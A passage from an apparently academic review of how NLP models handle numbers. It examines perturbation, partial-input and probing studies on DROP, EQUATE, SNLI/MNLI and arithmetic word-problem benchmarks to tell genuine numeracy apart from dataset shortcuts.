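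Ran and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite the comparison questions and swap the options. They also asked NAQANet+, their improved version of the model, about a city where 10.1 percent of residents were under 18 and 56.2 percent were between 18 and 24. When asked which group was larger, NAQANet+ chose the under-18s, the option named first. It gave the same answer when asked which group was smaller. This is a single example, but it tests the comparison more directly than a score does, because changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the correct answer.

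### Larger numbers, same answers

Wallace and colleagues next changed the numbers in DROP's validation paragraphs. For each paragraph, they picked a random positive whole number and either added it to every number or multiplied every number by it. In separate tests, they replaced digits with words, for example changing "75" to "seventy-five".

The test changed only the embeddings that the model received for the numbers, because editing the text itself could have invalidated the answer key. If the multiplier is 20, the model processes the 53-yard field goal as if it were 1,060 yards long, but the stored text still reads "53". When the model points to that position, the program copies "53" from the text, which matches the original answer. Adding the same positive number to every value, or multiplying every value by it, preserves their order, so the largest number stays in the same position.

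| Change to the paragraph's numbers | F1, all questions | F1, superlatives | Change in superlatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 67.7 | – |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 | −3.6 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 | −27.3 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 | −28.4 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 32.0 | −35.7 |
| Write 0 to 20 as words | 45.5 | 63.8 | −3.9 |
| Write 21 to 100 as words | 41.9 | 46.1 | −21.6 |

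The superlative column is easier to interpret than the other. Wallace and colleagues changed the numbers in the paragraphs but not in the questions, so some answers to the other questions may no longer have been valid. For instance, adding 50 to every touchdown distance gives more players a touchdown "longer than 20 yards".

They concluded that NAQANet had a strong grasp of numbers in its training range but could fail to extrapolate beyond it. "Training range" is a loose term here, since DROP's training paragraphs include some numbers in the millions. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Have You Seen That Number?*, found that measured quantities in those paragraphs, such as distances, had a median of 27. Multiplying 27 by a number from 11 to 100 gives between 297 and 2,700, which is unusual for a distance in DROP but well below the dataset's maximum. The model was mostly tested on numbers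 that were rare in training, at least in that kind of sentence.

The results for number words suggest that the model had difficulty with unfamiliar forms as well as unfamiliar sizes. Writing "75" as "seventy-five" leaves its value unchanged, yet performance on superlatives fell by 21.6 points when the researchers did this to numbers from 21 to 100. DROP usually uses words only for small numbers, so the model had seldom seen the larger ones spelled out.

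### A limited skill or a shortcut?

A model that ignored the numbers would have passed this test. If it always chose the first field goal in the paragraph when asked for the longest, it would give the same answers and get the same score before and after the change. NAQANet's large losses therefore show that its answers depended on the numbers in some way. The small loss after adding 1 to 20 would be weak evidence of numeracy on its own, because a model that ignored the numbers would show no loss. In HANS, by contrast, a model that follows the suspected shortcut fails.

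The losses on larger numbers could still come from a limited skill, if the model represented the order of familiar numbers much better than the order of unfamiliar ones. Or the model might have learned a shortcut based on which numbers tend to answer which questions. A 53-yard field goal is likely to be the longest in its game, and a 19-yard one the shortest, so a model could often answer correctly by associating "53" with "longest". This shortcut would also fail when the distances became 1,060 and 380 yards.

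A test could separate these explanations by using familiar numbers in unusual combinations, such as a game in which the 53-yard kick was the shortest. The shortcut would give the wrong answer there, but a limited ability to compare numbers would still give the right one. The changes Wallace and colleagues made all preserve the order of the numbers, so their DROP results fit either explanation. Their separate probes of the embeddings cannot show which is correct either.

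Kim and colleagues found similar losses in stronger models. They changed numbers in the text and updated the questions and answers to match. They altered only amounts of money, measured quantities and plain counts, since multiplying a date by 100 would make no sense.

| Model | Original F1 | Multiplied by 10 | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 49.2 | 34.1 | 26.0 |
| NumNet | 68.3 | 43.8 | 31.7 |
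| GenBERT | 72.3 | 47.6 | 45.1 |
| NumNet+ (with RoBERTa) | 84.4 | 66.0 | 58.8 |

NumNet is the most informative of these. Ran and colleagues designed it to receive the order of the numbers directly, as a network of arrows showing which numbers are larger than which. On comparison questions it scored 80.4 F1, compared with 75.9 for a version whose connections carried no information about order. Multiplying numbers by 100 leaves the arrows among them unchanged, yet NumNet lost more than half of its overall score. Losing track of which number is larger is therefore probably not the whole cause.

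The arithmetic does not explain the errors either, since NumNet, like NAQANet, chooses signs and leaves the calculation to code. Multiplying the numbers by 100 does not change which signs are right, because 100*a* − 100*b* = 100(*a* − *b*). A model that chose its signs from the surrounding words alone would not have been affected. The models may use a number's usual size to identify what it refers to, for example to distinguish a distance from an attendance figure. If so, unfamiliar sizes would disrupt their reading of the paragraph before any comparison or calculation.

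GenBERT is a version of BERT with extra training on artificial number problems. Kim and colleagues trained it on text that spells out each digit and its position. Its score on numbers multiplied by 100 rose from 45.1 to 64.0, still below the 71.1 it scored with the original numbers in the same format. This suggests that some of the original drop in score came from how numbers were represented in the input.

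Kim and colleagues also tested adding 10 or 100 to the numbers, but those results are less reliable. They changed the answers along with the text, citing the distributive law, which justifies this for multiplication but not for addition. If 150 men set out and 25 fall sick, 125 remain well. Adding 10 to both numbers gives 160 − 35, which is still 125, but adding 10 to the answer gives 135. If they applied their rule as described, the answer key was wrong for many subtraction questions. NumNet scored 61.1 after they added 10 and 60.8 after they added 100. A faulty key would produce similar scores like these, because it would mark the same questions wrong in both cases.

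### EQUATE: numbers in natural language inference

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) brought numbers into NLI with five test sets. Three use sentences people wrote for other purposes, and two use pairs a program generated from mathematics problems. In one pair, the premise is that a candidate held 48 percent of the vote with 99.6 percent of precincts counted, and the hypothesis is that he failed to get 50 percent. A reader has to work out that the remaining precincts could not make up the difference.

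The researchers tested nine published models, all trained on MNLI, and compared them with a rule that always gives the most common label in each test set. They also built Q-REAS, a symbolic system that follows written rules. It extracts each quantity with its unit, looks for comparable quantities in the premise and hypothesis, and tries to combine them into an equation. From "I had 3 apples but gave one to my brother", it can calculate 3 − 1 = 2 and conclude that "I have two apples" follows.

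| Test set | Source | Pairs | Most common label (%) | Nine models (%) | Q-REAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | Earlier NLI tests | 166 | 57.8 | 47.0–68.1 | 56.6 |
| NewsNLI | CNN articles and summaries | 968 | 50.7 | 56.0–72.8 | 61.1 |
| RedditNLI | Economics headlines | 250 | 58.4 | 29.6–55.2 | 50.8 |
| Stress Test | Algebra problems | 7,500 | 33.3 | 21.8–36.9 | 63.3 |
| AwpNLI | Arithmetic problems | 722 | 50.0 | 42.2–50.7 | 71.5 |

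The nine models scored an average of 0.7 points below the most-common-label rule across the five sets. The best of them, OpenAI's original GPT, scored 5.8 points above the rule, and Q-REAS scored 10.6 points above it. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that most of the models could not reason about quantities and relied on cues in the wording.

The average combines very different results across the test sets. All nine models beat the rule on the news sentences, where BERT reached 72.8 percent, but none exceeded 50.7 percent on the arithmetic problems. In a typical arithmetic problem, the premise is that a farmer has 6,048 lambs, each black or white, and 193 are white. The hypothesis gives the number of black lambs as either 5,855, which is correct, or a wrong number close to it. Matching words doesn't help, because the correct and incorrect hypotheses use the same words and neither number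 appears in the premise.

The comparison rule is also harder to beat than it may seem, because it uses the label frequencies in each test set, which a model trained on MNLI has no access to. On RedditNLI it scored 58.4 percent, while guessing evenly among three labels would score about 33. The models also had little opportunity to learn arithmetic, since most MNLI examples do not involve quantities. EQUATE is therefore good evidence that training on MNLI did not produce arithmetic ability, but weaker evidence about what such models could learn.

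### The shortcut inside the stress test

The largest of the five sets came from Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They took sentences from algebra problems and generated a hypothesis for each by rule:

- **Entailment:** they changed a number and put "more than" or "less than" before it, so that "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" implies "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement".
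- **Contradiction:** they either changed a number or kept it and put "more than" or "less than" before it, with equal probability.
- **Neutral:** they swapped the premise and hypothesis of an entailed pair, since having less than 750 pounds does not settle whether Tim has 350.

None of the six models that Naik and colleagues tested beat random guessing. The researchers examined 4,337 errors shared by the best and worst models. In 78 percent of them, the models had answered "entailment" for a pair that was neutral or contradictory, as expected if they were matching words. Most of the other errors were entailed pairs with "more than" or "less than" that the models had labeled contradictions. Naik and colleagues suggested that crowd workers had often used these phrases when writing contradictions for MNLI. The errors are better evidence of shortcuts than the low scores alone, because they follow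 two patterns the models could have learned from the training data.

However, a high score on this test would not be good evidence of numeracy. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that three simple rules could score more than 80 percent on it. Given the recipe, a model could do this without using the numbers by answering "neutral" when "more than" or "less than" is in the premise, "entailment" when it is in the hypothesis, and "contradiction" when it is in neither. If the original sentences contain neither phrase and the labels are equally common, this gets all the neutral and entailed pairs and half of the contradictions right, for 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or 83 percent.

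Q-REAS, which does compare quantities, scored only 63.3 percent. A system that does some of the intended reasoning can thus score lower than one that does none. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model would learn numerical reasoning from as few as 50 examples, and the rules offered another explanation for why models improved so quickly with a little training on this test.

### Changing one number in a news sentence

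Ravichander and colleagues also ran a perturbation test on NewsNLI. They selected entailed pairs with a quantity in both sentences and changed the quantity in the hypothesis, producing just over 200 contradictory pairs. For example, where both sentences gave 79 deaths in a crash, they changed 79 to 80 in the hypothesis. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.04 percent on the original pairs to 51.18 percent on the altered ones, while Q-REAS's rose from 75.36 to 98.1 percent.

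They took GPT's fall in accuracy to suggest that it relied on verbal cues rather than numerical reasoning. But a model that ignored the number would have given the same answer to both versions of each pair. GPT answered "entailment" on 72 percent of the original pairs, so if it had ignored the number, it would have done the same on the altered ones, and its accuracy there could not have exceeded 28 percent. Its actual accuracy was 51 percent, so its answer changed with the number in many cases.

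GPT probably detected the change in more cases than its score indicates. Ravichander and colleagues report that 42.7 percent of its errors on the altered pairs were "neutral" answers where the correct label was "contradiction". These errors occurred on about 21 percent of all the pairs. If both labels counted as correct rejections, as they do in HANS, GPT would have scored about 72 percent, the same as before the change.

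"Neutral" is sometimes a reasonable answer. The pairs are contradictions only if both sentences describe the same crash and each number means exactly that many. The researchers stated these assumptions, but nothing available to the models indicated that they applied.

Even so, a model could notice the change without numeracy. It could detect that the number in the hypothesis no longer matches the one in the premise by comparing the characters "79" and "80", without knowing which is larger. Q-REAS's near-perfect score may not show numeracy either, since the altered pairs mostly require checking whether two quantities are equal. Its much lower scores on the arithmetic and algebra sets better measure its ability to calculate.

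### Training on one range and testing on another

Rozen and colleagues controlled the range of numbers more strictly. They made NLI pairs by varying the numbers and the phrases "more than" and "less than" in sentences based on MNLI. For example, a union with more than 4 thousand members has more than 3 thousand, but it may or may not have more than 5 thousand, so the second pair is neutral. BERT trained only on MNLI scored 40 percent and recognised fewer than 2 percent of the neutral pairs.

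After further training on 10,000 of the new examples, with numbers from 2 to 999, BERT seemed to have learned the task. The researchers then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299 leveled off below 70 percent, even after 20,000 examples. It was about as accurate on numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 as on those from 200 to 299. The researchers had kept the sentence templates the same, so unfamiliar grammar could not explain the difference.

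This is a stronger result than the one on DROP, because 60 to 79 are ordinary two-digit numbers, no larger than many that BERT would have seen in pre-training. Some of the remaining accuracy may not have come from comparing numbers. For instance, when a premise gives an exact number, the hypothesis is never neutral, so the wording alone rules out one of the three labels.

Rozen and colleagues suggested that BERT had mostly memorised how specific pairs of numbers compare. That would have been feasible because there are only 20 numbers from 30 to 49, and so at most 400 ordered pairs. Each number can appear alone, after "more than" or after "less than", which gives nine combinations of phrasing per pair and at most 3,600 cases. With 20,000 training examples, BERT would have seen each case more than five times on average, and the test on the same range would mostly have repeated cases from training.

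Instead of memorising pairs, BERT might have learned the order of the numbers from 30 to 49, without learning the order of other numbers. The experiment could have distinguished these possibilities by leaving some pairs out of training, such as 34 and 47, while keeping both numbers in other pairs. BERT could then have compared the omitted pairs reliably only if it had learned the order.

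## Taking away the question or the passage

The perturbation tests on DROP and EQUATE changed the numbers but left each example complete, whereas partial-input tests remove part of the example or scramble it. In 2018 two research groups ran this kind of test on NLI by withholding the premise.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label, which scores 34.3 percent on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses. It scored 67.0 percent on SNLI, and 53.9 and 52.3 percent on MNLI's two test sets, where always giving the most common label scores about 35 percent.

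Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural classifier on ten NLI datasets, giving it only the hypothesis. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. It reached 69.0 percent on SNLI. On another dataset it scored 86.6 percent, compared with 80.6 for the best published system, which used both the premise and the hypothesis.

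The cues came from the way crowd workers wrote. Workers on SNLI received an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Their instructions gave an example about two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradictory one had the pets sitting on a couch. Many workers seem to have followed this pattern. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses often used general words such as "animal", and that neutral ones added a cause or purpose. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since sleeping rules out most other activities. Workers also often replaced an exact number with "some" or "at least" when writing an entailed hypothesis.

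Such cues also appear in data written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers did well on NLI data of this kind. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) was most confident about contradictions, where its most useful words included "not" and "nobody".

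These classifiers show that the datasets contain cues. To find out how much ordinary NLI models relied on them, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three ordinary models scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard examples, since the classifier got all of them wrong. The models were also using either the premise or cues that the classifier had missed.

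*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this more directly. Srikanth and Rudinger took 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A girl debates eating at a certain restaurant". The pair was neutral when the premise had her looking at the building, and became a contradiction when the new premise had her enjoying food there. A model that followed only the hypothesis would keep the old label and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, was right 76 to 90 percent of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42 percent of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. They concluded that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might ignore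 the premise, not proof that they do.

A low score on such a test is hard to interpret too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Neither word alone revealed the label, so a classifier given only one of the sentences could do no better than chance from the code words, but a model given both could score 100 percent by memorising nine combinations. They found a milder case in the real SNLI, where adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. For instance, the word "camera" helped it label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, probably because children near cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling.

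Dua and colleagues, who created DROP, had made a similar check by training QANet, the reading model behind NAQANet, with the passages blanked out. It scored only 8.1 F1, which they hoped meant that DROP's biases were small. Two years later, another group found a strong cue in one type of question, which the low average had not revealed.

### Scrambled and shortened questions

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, tested six DROP models, including NAQANet, GenBERT and NumNet+. They did not retrain the models and changed only the test examples. They took 5,850 questions with numerical answers and 998 comparison questions from DROP's validation set. The table gives F1 scores on all 6,848 questions.

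| Model | Original | Question's words shuffled | First five words of question | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 45.7 | 37.2 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| MTMSN | 78.0 | 50.0 | 22.8 | 11.0 |
| NeRd | 79.0 | 61.1 | 25.7 | 14.4 |
| GenBERT | 73.3 | 55.8 | 19.2 | 11.6 |
| TASE | 79.2 | 34.4 | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| NumNet+ | 79.8 | 45.6 | 22.5 | 9.4 |

Five of the six models still scored above 35 F1 when all the words in the question were shuffled. By comparison, picking answers at random according to their frequency in the training set gave an exact match only 2.5 percent of the time. NAQANet lost the least, keeping about four fifths of its score.

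Al-Negheimish and colleagues expected results near chance because shuffling a question's words can destroy its meaning, but often enough remains to recover it. One of their questions is how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. Shuffled, it begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population", and a person with the passage could still work out what it means. The scores show that the models often did not need word order, but not that they ignored the question. They are also little evidence about numeracy, since the passage and all its numbers were still there.

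Keeping only the first five words of each question removes more information. The questions average 12 words, and the one about the population becomes "How many years did it", which leaves out what happened during those years. The models still scored between 19 and 26 F1.

Some of that performance probably came from guessing among a few likely answers. NeRd scored 32.8 F1 on the shortened questions when the passage contained at most 12 numbers, and 19.0 when it contained more than 23. Given only the first two words, it was exactly right on 17.8 percent of the questions whose answers were among the ten most common, and on 4.2 percent of the rest.

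### NAQANet's comparison score

The tests with replaced passages bear more directly on the 2019 findings about numeracy. Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept each question intact but replaced its passage with one that lacked the information needed to answer it. One test used a random passage from the same set of questions. Another used only the sentence "This is a sentence." The last used the same unrelated passage from DROP's test set for every question.

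Overall scores fell to between 8 and 17 F1, but the results on comparison questions were different. The table shows how many comparison questions each model answered correctly with the proper passage, and the percentage of those answers that stayed correct. MTMSN could not run on the one-sentence passage.

| Model | Correct with proper passage | Still correct: random passage (%) | Still correct: one sentence (%) | Still correct: same unrelated passage (%) |
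|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 97.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56.2 | – | 58.2 |
| NeRd | 758 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| GenBERT | 704 | 56.7 | 24.9 | 36.9 |
| TASE | 829 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 55.6 |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22.2 | 16.5 | 27.5 |

A model that guessed between two options whenever the passage was no help would keep about half of its correct answers by luck. NAQANet kept at least 95 percent of them. The passage had almost no effect on which option NAQANet chose for these questions, so the model can't have been comparing the numbers in the passage.

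NAQANet's design allows this because the model can copy its answer to an either-or question from the question itself. It combines the question with a summary of the passage before choosing, but nothing in training forces it to use that summary if the question alone predicts the answer, which it often does. Ran and colleagues had found that the first option is correct in many of DROP's comparison questions. Other questions need only general knowledge. Al-Negheimish and colleagues mention questions that ask whether a place has more households or more people, and the answer is the same nearly everywhere.

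NumNet+ kept only 16 to 28 percent of its correct answers, fewer than if it had guessed between the two options. It must often have answered with neither, giving words or a number from the new passage instead. Its answers clearly depended on the passage, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues attribute this to its network of the passage's numbers. A model has to depend on the passage to compare its numbers, but this dependence does not prove that NumNet+ compared them correctly.

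The finding undercuts one of the main results in the 2019 study of numeracy. Wallace and colleagues had taken NAQANet's 89.0 F1 on either-or comparisons as evidence that it could compare quantities. If the model gave nearly all the same answers without the relevant quantities, most of that score could have come from cues in the questions. Their test with larger numbers might have revealed the problem if the score had stayed the same, but they reported its results only for superlatives and for all questions together.

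The two studies selected their questions differently, though. Wallace and colleagues used word templates and found 477 either-or questions, of which NAQANet got 86 percent, or about 410, exactly right. Al-Negheimish and colleagues looked for questions with comparative adjectives or adverbs, and NAQANet got 64 percent of their 998 questions right. When given an unrelated passage, it lost at most 32 of its 635 correct answers. If those 635 included all of the earlier 410, NAQANet would have kept at least 378 of the 410, or 92 percent. Neither paper reports the overlap, so the size of the effect on the original score is uncertain.

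The result also does not cover superlative questions with numbers as answers, such as the length of the longest field goal. NAQANet scored 69.2 F1 on these. Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not report them separately, but their totals suggest that the passage mattered. With random passages, NAQANet answered about 1,090 questions exactly right, and about 621 of those were comparison questions. It therefore got at most 469 of the 5,850 questions with number answers right, or 8 percent, compared with about 41 percent with the proper passages. NAQANet's superlative score is thus better evidence that it used the numbers than its comparison score is, although it might still have learned which distances tend to be the longest.

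The same totals show why the check by Dua and colleagues had looked reassuring. Their question-only model got 4.3 percent of the validation set exactly right, or about 408 questions. NAQANet, given random passages, got more than that right among the comparison questions alone. Comparison questions make up only about a tenth of the validation set, so even a strong cue in them has little effect on the average.

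### School word problems without the question

Arithmetic word problems for young children are a simpler test because the text is short and the question is usually a separate sentence at the end. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) used two standard collections, MAWPS (2,373 problems) and ASDiv-A (1,218 problems). The models they tested read a problem and produce an expression such as 8 − 3, which a program then evaluates.

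They trained the models on complete problems but removed the questions from the test set. In one problem, Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5, and Jack gave 3 to Mary. Without the question, a reader can't tell whose pens to count. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results on SVAMP, a challenge set described below.

| Model | MAWPS | MAWPS, no question | ASDiv-A | ASDiv-A, no question | SVAMP | SVAMP, no question |
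|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 86.7 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 58.7 | 40.3 | 29.2 |
| GTS | 88.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 60.7 | 41.0 | 28.6 |
| Graph2Tree | 88.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 64.4 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| Model without word order | 77.9 | – | 51.2 | – | 18.3 | – |
| Most common form of equation | 17.7 | – | 21.2 | – | 11.7 | – |

Graph2Tree, the best of the three main models, solved 77.7 percent of MAWPS problems and 64.4 percent of ASDiv-A problems with the questions removed. Patel and colleagues took this to suggest that the models exploit patterns in the rest of the text. A person might do fairly well too, since if a problem says that Jack gave some pens away, the obvious question is how many he has left. A model that can guess a missing question may still use the question when it is there.

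The next results from Patel and colleagues show that the models used the question at least some of the time. Following Gururangan and colleagues, they called a problem "hard" if the model had failed to solve it without the question. A model that ignored questions would give the same wrong answers with the questions restored, and so would score zero on the hard problems. Graph2Tree solved 63.3 percent of the hard ASDiv-A problems, and those it solved made up about 23 percent of the whole collection. On MAWPS, Seq2Seq was equally accurate on easy and hard problems, at about 87 percent. Most of the models' successes were on easy problems, as Patel and colleagues emphasised, but most of the problems were easy by their definition.

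They also built a model that had no information about word order. It solved 77.9 percent of MAWPS, about the same share as Graph2Tree solved without the question. The weights it gave to each word showed that it usually relied on just one. For a problem in which John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, it put all its weight on "every" and correctly predicted 3 × 8. They then changed the problem so that John delivers 24 letters in all, 3 at every house, and the unknown is the number of houses. The model still relied on "every" and predicted 3 × 24, so its answer was 72 houses instead of 8.

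This is direct evidence of a shortcut in one model, because the researchers could identify the word and show that the answer was wrong when the word no longer indicated multiplication. They argued that such a crude model should not be able to score well on a good test of arithmetic, but they did not claim that the stronger models worked the same way. Word-problem datasets may themselves encourage such shortcuts. *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2022) describes them as either quite small or highly repetitive in their wording.

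To test the stronger models, Patel and colleagues wrote SVAMP (Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems). They started with 100 problems from ASDiv-A and varied them to make 1,000, none of which needs more than two operations. The variations were of three kinds:

- **Question sensitivity:** the question changes, for example to how many pens Mary has now, so that the answer becomes 5 + 3.
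- **Reasoning ability:** the events change, for example so that Mary gives Jack 3 pens, and he ends up with 8 + 3.
- **Structural invariance:** the order of the text changes, or the problem gains an irrelevant number, but the answer stays the same.

Graph2Tree, trained on both older collections, scored 43.8 percent, the best result in the main experiments. Its score rose by 13.7 points when the researchers left out the 462 problems with changed questions, so it must have solved only about 28 percent of those problems, as one would expect if it often answered the usual question instead of the one in the text.

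Graph2Tree also did worse on problems with three numbers than on those with two. Its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 25.4 percent on SVAMP and from 93.3 to 59.0 percent on ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly connect numbers with their context. SVAMP is good evidence that high scores on the older collections overstated what these models could do, but its overall score does not distinguish reliance on a shortcut from difficulty choosing among several numbers.

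### Training on part of the input, or only testing on it

The hypothesis-only classifiers were trained and tested without premises, so they could learn only what the hypothesis reveals about the label. Their success shows that the dataset contains such cues, but an ordinary model trained on complete pairs might still learn something else. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes the existence of a cue from a model's use of it. Patel and colleagues tested models trained on complete problems, with no special pressure to do without the question. When one of these models still answers correctly after the question is removed, the result is stronger evidence of what that model relies on.

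| Training | Test | Example | What correct answers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the input | The same part | Hypothesis-only classifiers | The dataset contains a cue |
| Complete input | Part of the input | Word problems without questions | This model can do without the missing part |
| Complete input | One part swapped with another example's | DROP questions with random passages | This model's answer does not depend on the swapped part |

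However, incomplete or scrambled text is unlike anything a model sees in training. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) measured this difference by hiding words from BERT and RoBERTa. On a dataset of short texts, hiding two important words moved the models' internal representations far from those of ordinary examples. A model's behavior on such input may therefore be a poor guide to its normal behavior.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. TASE fell from 79.2 to 34.4 F1 when the words in the questions were shuffled, perhaps because it relied on word order to understand them or because the garbled text disrupted it in some other way. High scores are harder to dismiss, since strange input would not usually help a model find the right answer. But a model might fall back on a cue only when the text gives it nothing better, so a high score doesn't show that it uses the cue on normal input.

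One remedy is to include damaged text in training so that it is no longer unfamiliar, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) also trained models on altered text, to separate errors caused by lost information from errors caused by malformed input. But retraining produces a different model from the one whose behaviour was in question.

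Swapping parts between examples avoids some of this, because each part is ordinary text and only the pairing is odd. The DROP study did this with its random passages. NAQANet kept nearly all its correct comparisons with both the random passages and the one-sentence passage, so the strangeness of the input probably does not explain its result. GenBERT kept 57 percent with random passages but only 25 percent with the single sentence, so the choice of replacement mattered a lot for that model.

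In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) turned swapping into a general test. For NLI, they took pairs that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from another pair. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Models trained on MNLI changed their answers only 47 to 82 percent of the time. On RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, the figure was at least 97 percent.

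Models did not always rely on strong cues in the data. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, models trained on only part of the input did far better than always giving the most common answer, yet models with the complete input changed their answers at least 97 percent of the time after a swap. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this reliance either. On MNLI, GPT-3 became more accurate when its prompt included more worked examples, but the share of answers it changed after a swap fell from 93 percent with no examples to 62 percent with three sets of examples.

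Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on lexical overlap could get a nearly perfect score on their test and still fail HANS. Two randomly paired sentences rarely share many words, so such a model would stop answering "entailment" after the swap.

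## Reading numbers out of a model's embeddings

To find out how NAQANet could rank field goals by length, Wallace and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to read the size and order of numbers from embeddings alone. A probe receives no question or paragraph, so it can't use the cues that may have raised NAQANet's score on DROP's either-or questions.

### Three tasks for a probe

The probes had three tasks:

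- list maximum: pick the largest of five numbers from their embeddings
- decoding: output a number's value, so that the embedding of "five" gives 5.0
- addition: output the sum of two numbers from their embeddings

For list maximum, Wallace and colleagues used a recurrent network as the probe. It read the five embeddings in turn and gave each position a probability. For decoding, they tried linear regression, which takes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and a three-layer network. They used a similar three-layer network for addition.

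The researchers tested each probe on numbers it had not seen in training, so that it could not succeed by memorising each number's value. They shuffled a range such as 0 to 99, then used 80 percent of the numbers for training and 20 percent for testing. They repeated this for five shuffles, the same five for every embedding, and averaged the results. In the addition test, both numbers in every pair came from the unseen 20 percent. For list maximum, they kept the five numbers in each list close together, because numbers picked at random from a large range would be far apart and easy to rank.

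The embeddings differ in how they divide up text. GloVe and word2vec learn a vector for each whole word, including numbers such as "75", from the words that appear near it. ELMo, a language model from 2018, builds its vectors from a word's characters. BERT breaks uncommon words into pieces from a list of about 30,000. The researchers also took the embeddings from NAQANet after its training on DROP, and they trained new character-reading networks together with the probe. For comparison, they used random vectors and untrained character networks with random settings.

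### What the probes recovered

Guessing among five positions gives an accuracy of 0.20 on list maximum. For decoding and addition, the measure was the root mean squared error (RMSE). If *yᵢ* is the true value in test case *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the probe's output and there are *N* cases, then

RMSE = √((1/*N*) Σᵢ (*ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²).

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the same units as the numbers and weights large errors heavily. A probe that had learned nothing about individual numbers could do no better than always guess the mean. For the whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, the mean is 4,999.5, and always guessing it gives an RMSE of √((10,000² − 1)/12), about 2,887. The probe's RMSE on random vectors was 2,883, so it learned nothing from them that carried over to unseen numbers.

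| Embedding | List maximum, 0–99 | List maximum, 0–9,999 | Decoding RMSE, 0–99 | Decoding RMSE, 0–9,999 | Addition RMSE, 0–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.16 | 0.21 | 29.86 | 2,883 | 4,389 |
| word2vec | 0.90 | 0.71 | 2.34 | 333 | 210 |
| GloVe | 0.90 | 0.72 | 2.23 | 174 | 180 |
| ELMo | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.35 | 62 | 46 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.52 | 3.21 | 432 | 455 |
| NAQANet | 0.91 | 0.72 | 2.99 | 62 | 90 |
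| NAQANet without GloVe | 0.88 | 0.82 | 2.87 | 35 | 61 |
| Character network, trained | 0.97 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 12 | 15 |
| Character network, untrained | 0.97 | 0.84 | 2.64 | 44 | 69 |
| The number's value itself | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 276 | 654 |

On the largest range, GloVe's decoding error was about 6 percent of the error from guessing the mean, and BERT's was about 15 percent, so both embeddings contain a good deal of information about size. Wallace and colleagues called this information fine-grained, which fits the smaller ranges better than the largest. With an RMSE of 174, a probe could not reliably tell 4,300 from 4,400.

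A low score in the table may mean only that the probe had difficulty learning. For the test in the last row, the embedding was just the number's value on a logarithmic scale, so no information was missing. Yet for numbers up to 9,999, the probes did worse with it than with GloVe on all three tasks. The researchers had trouble training probes on it even after trying many designs.

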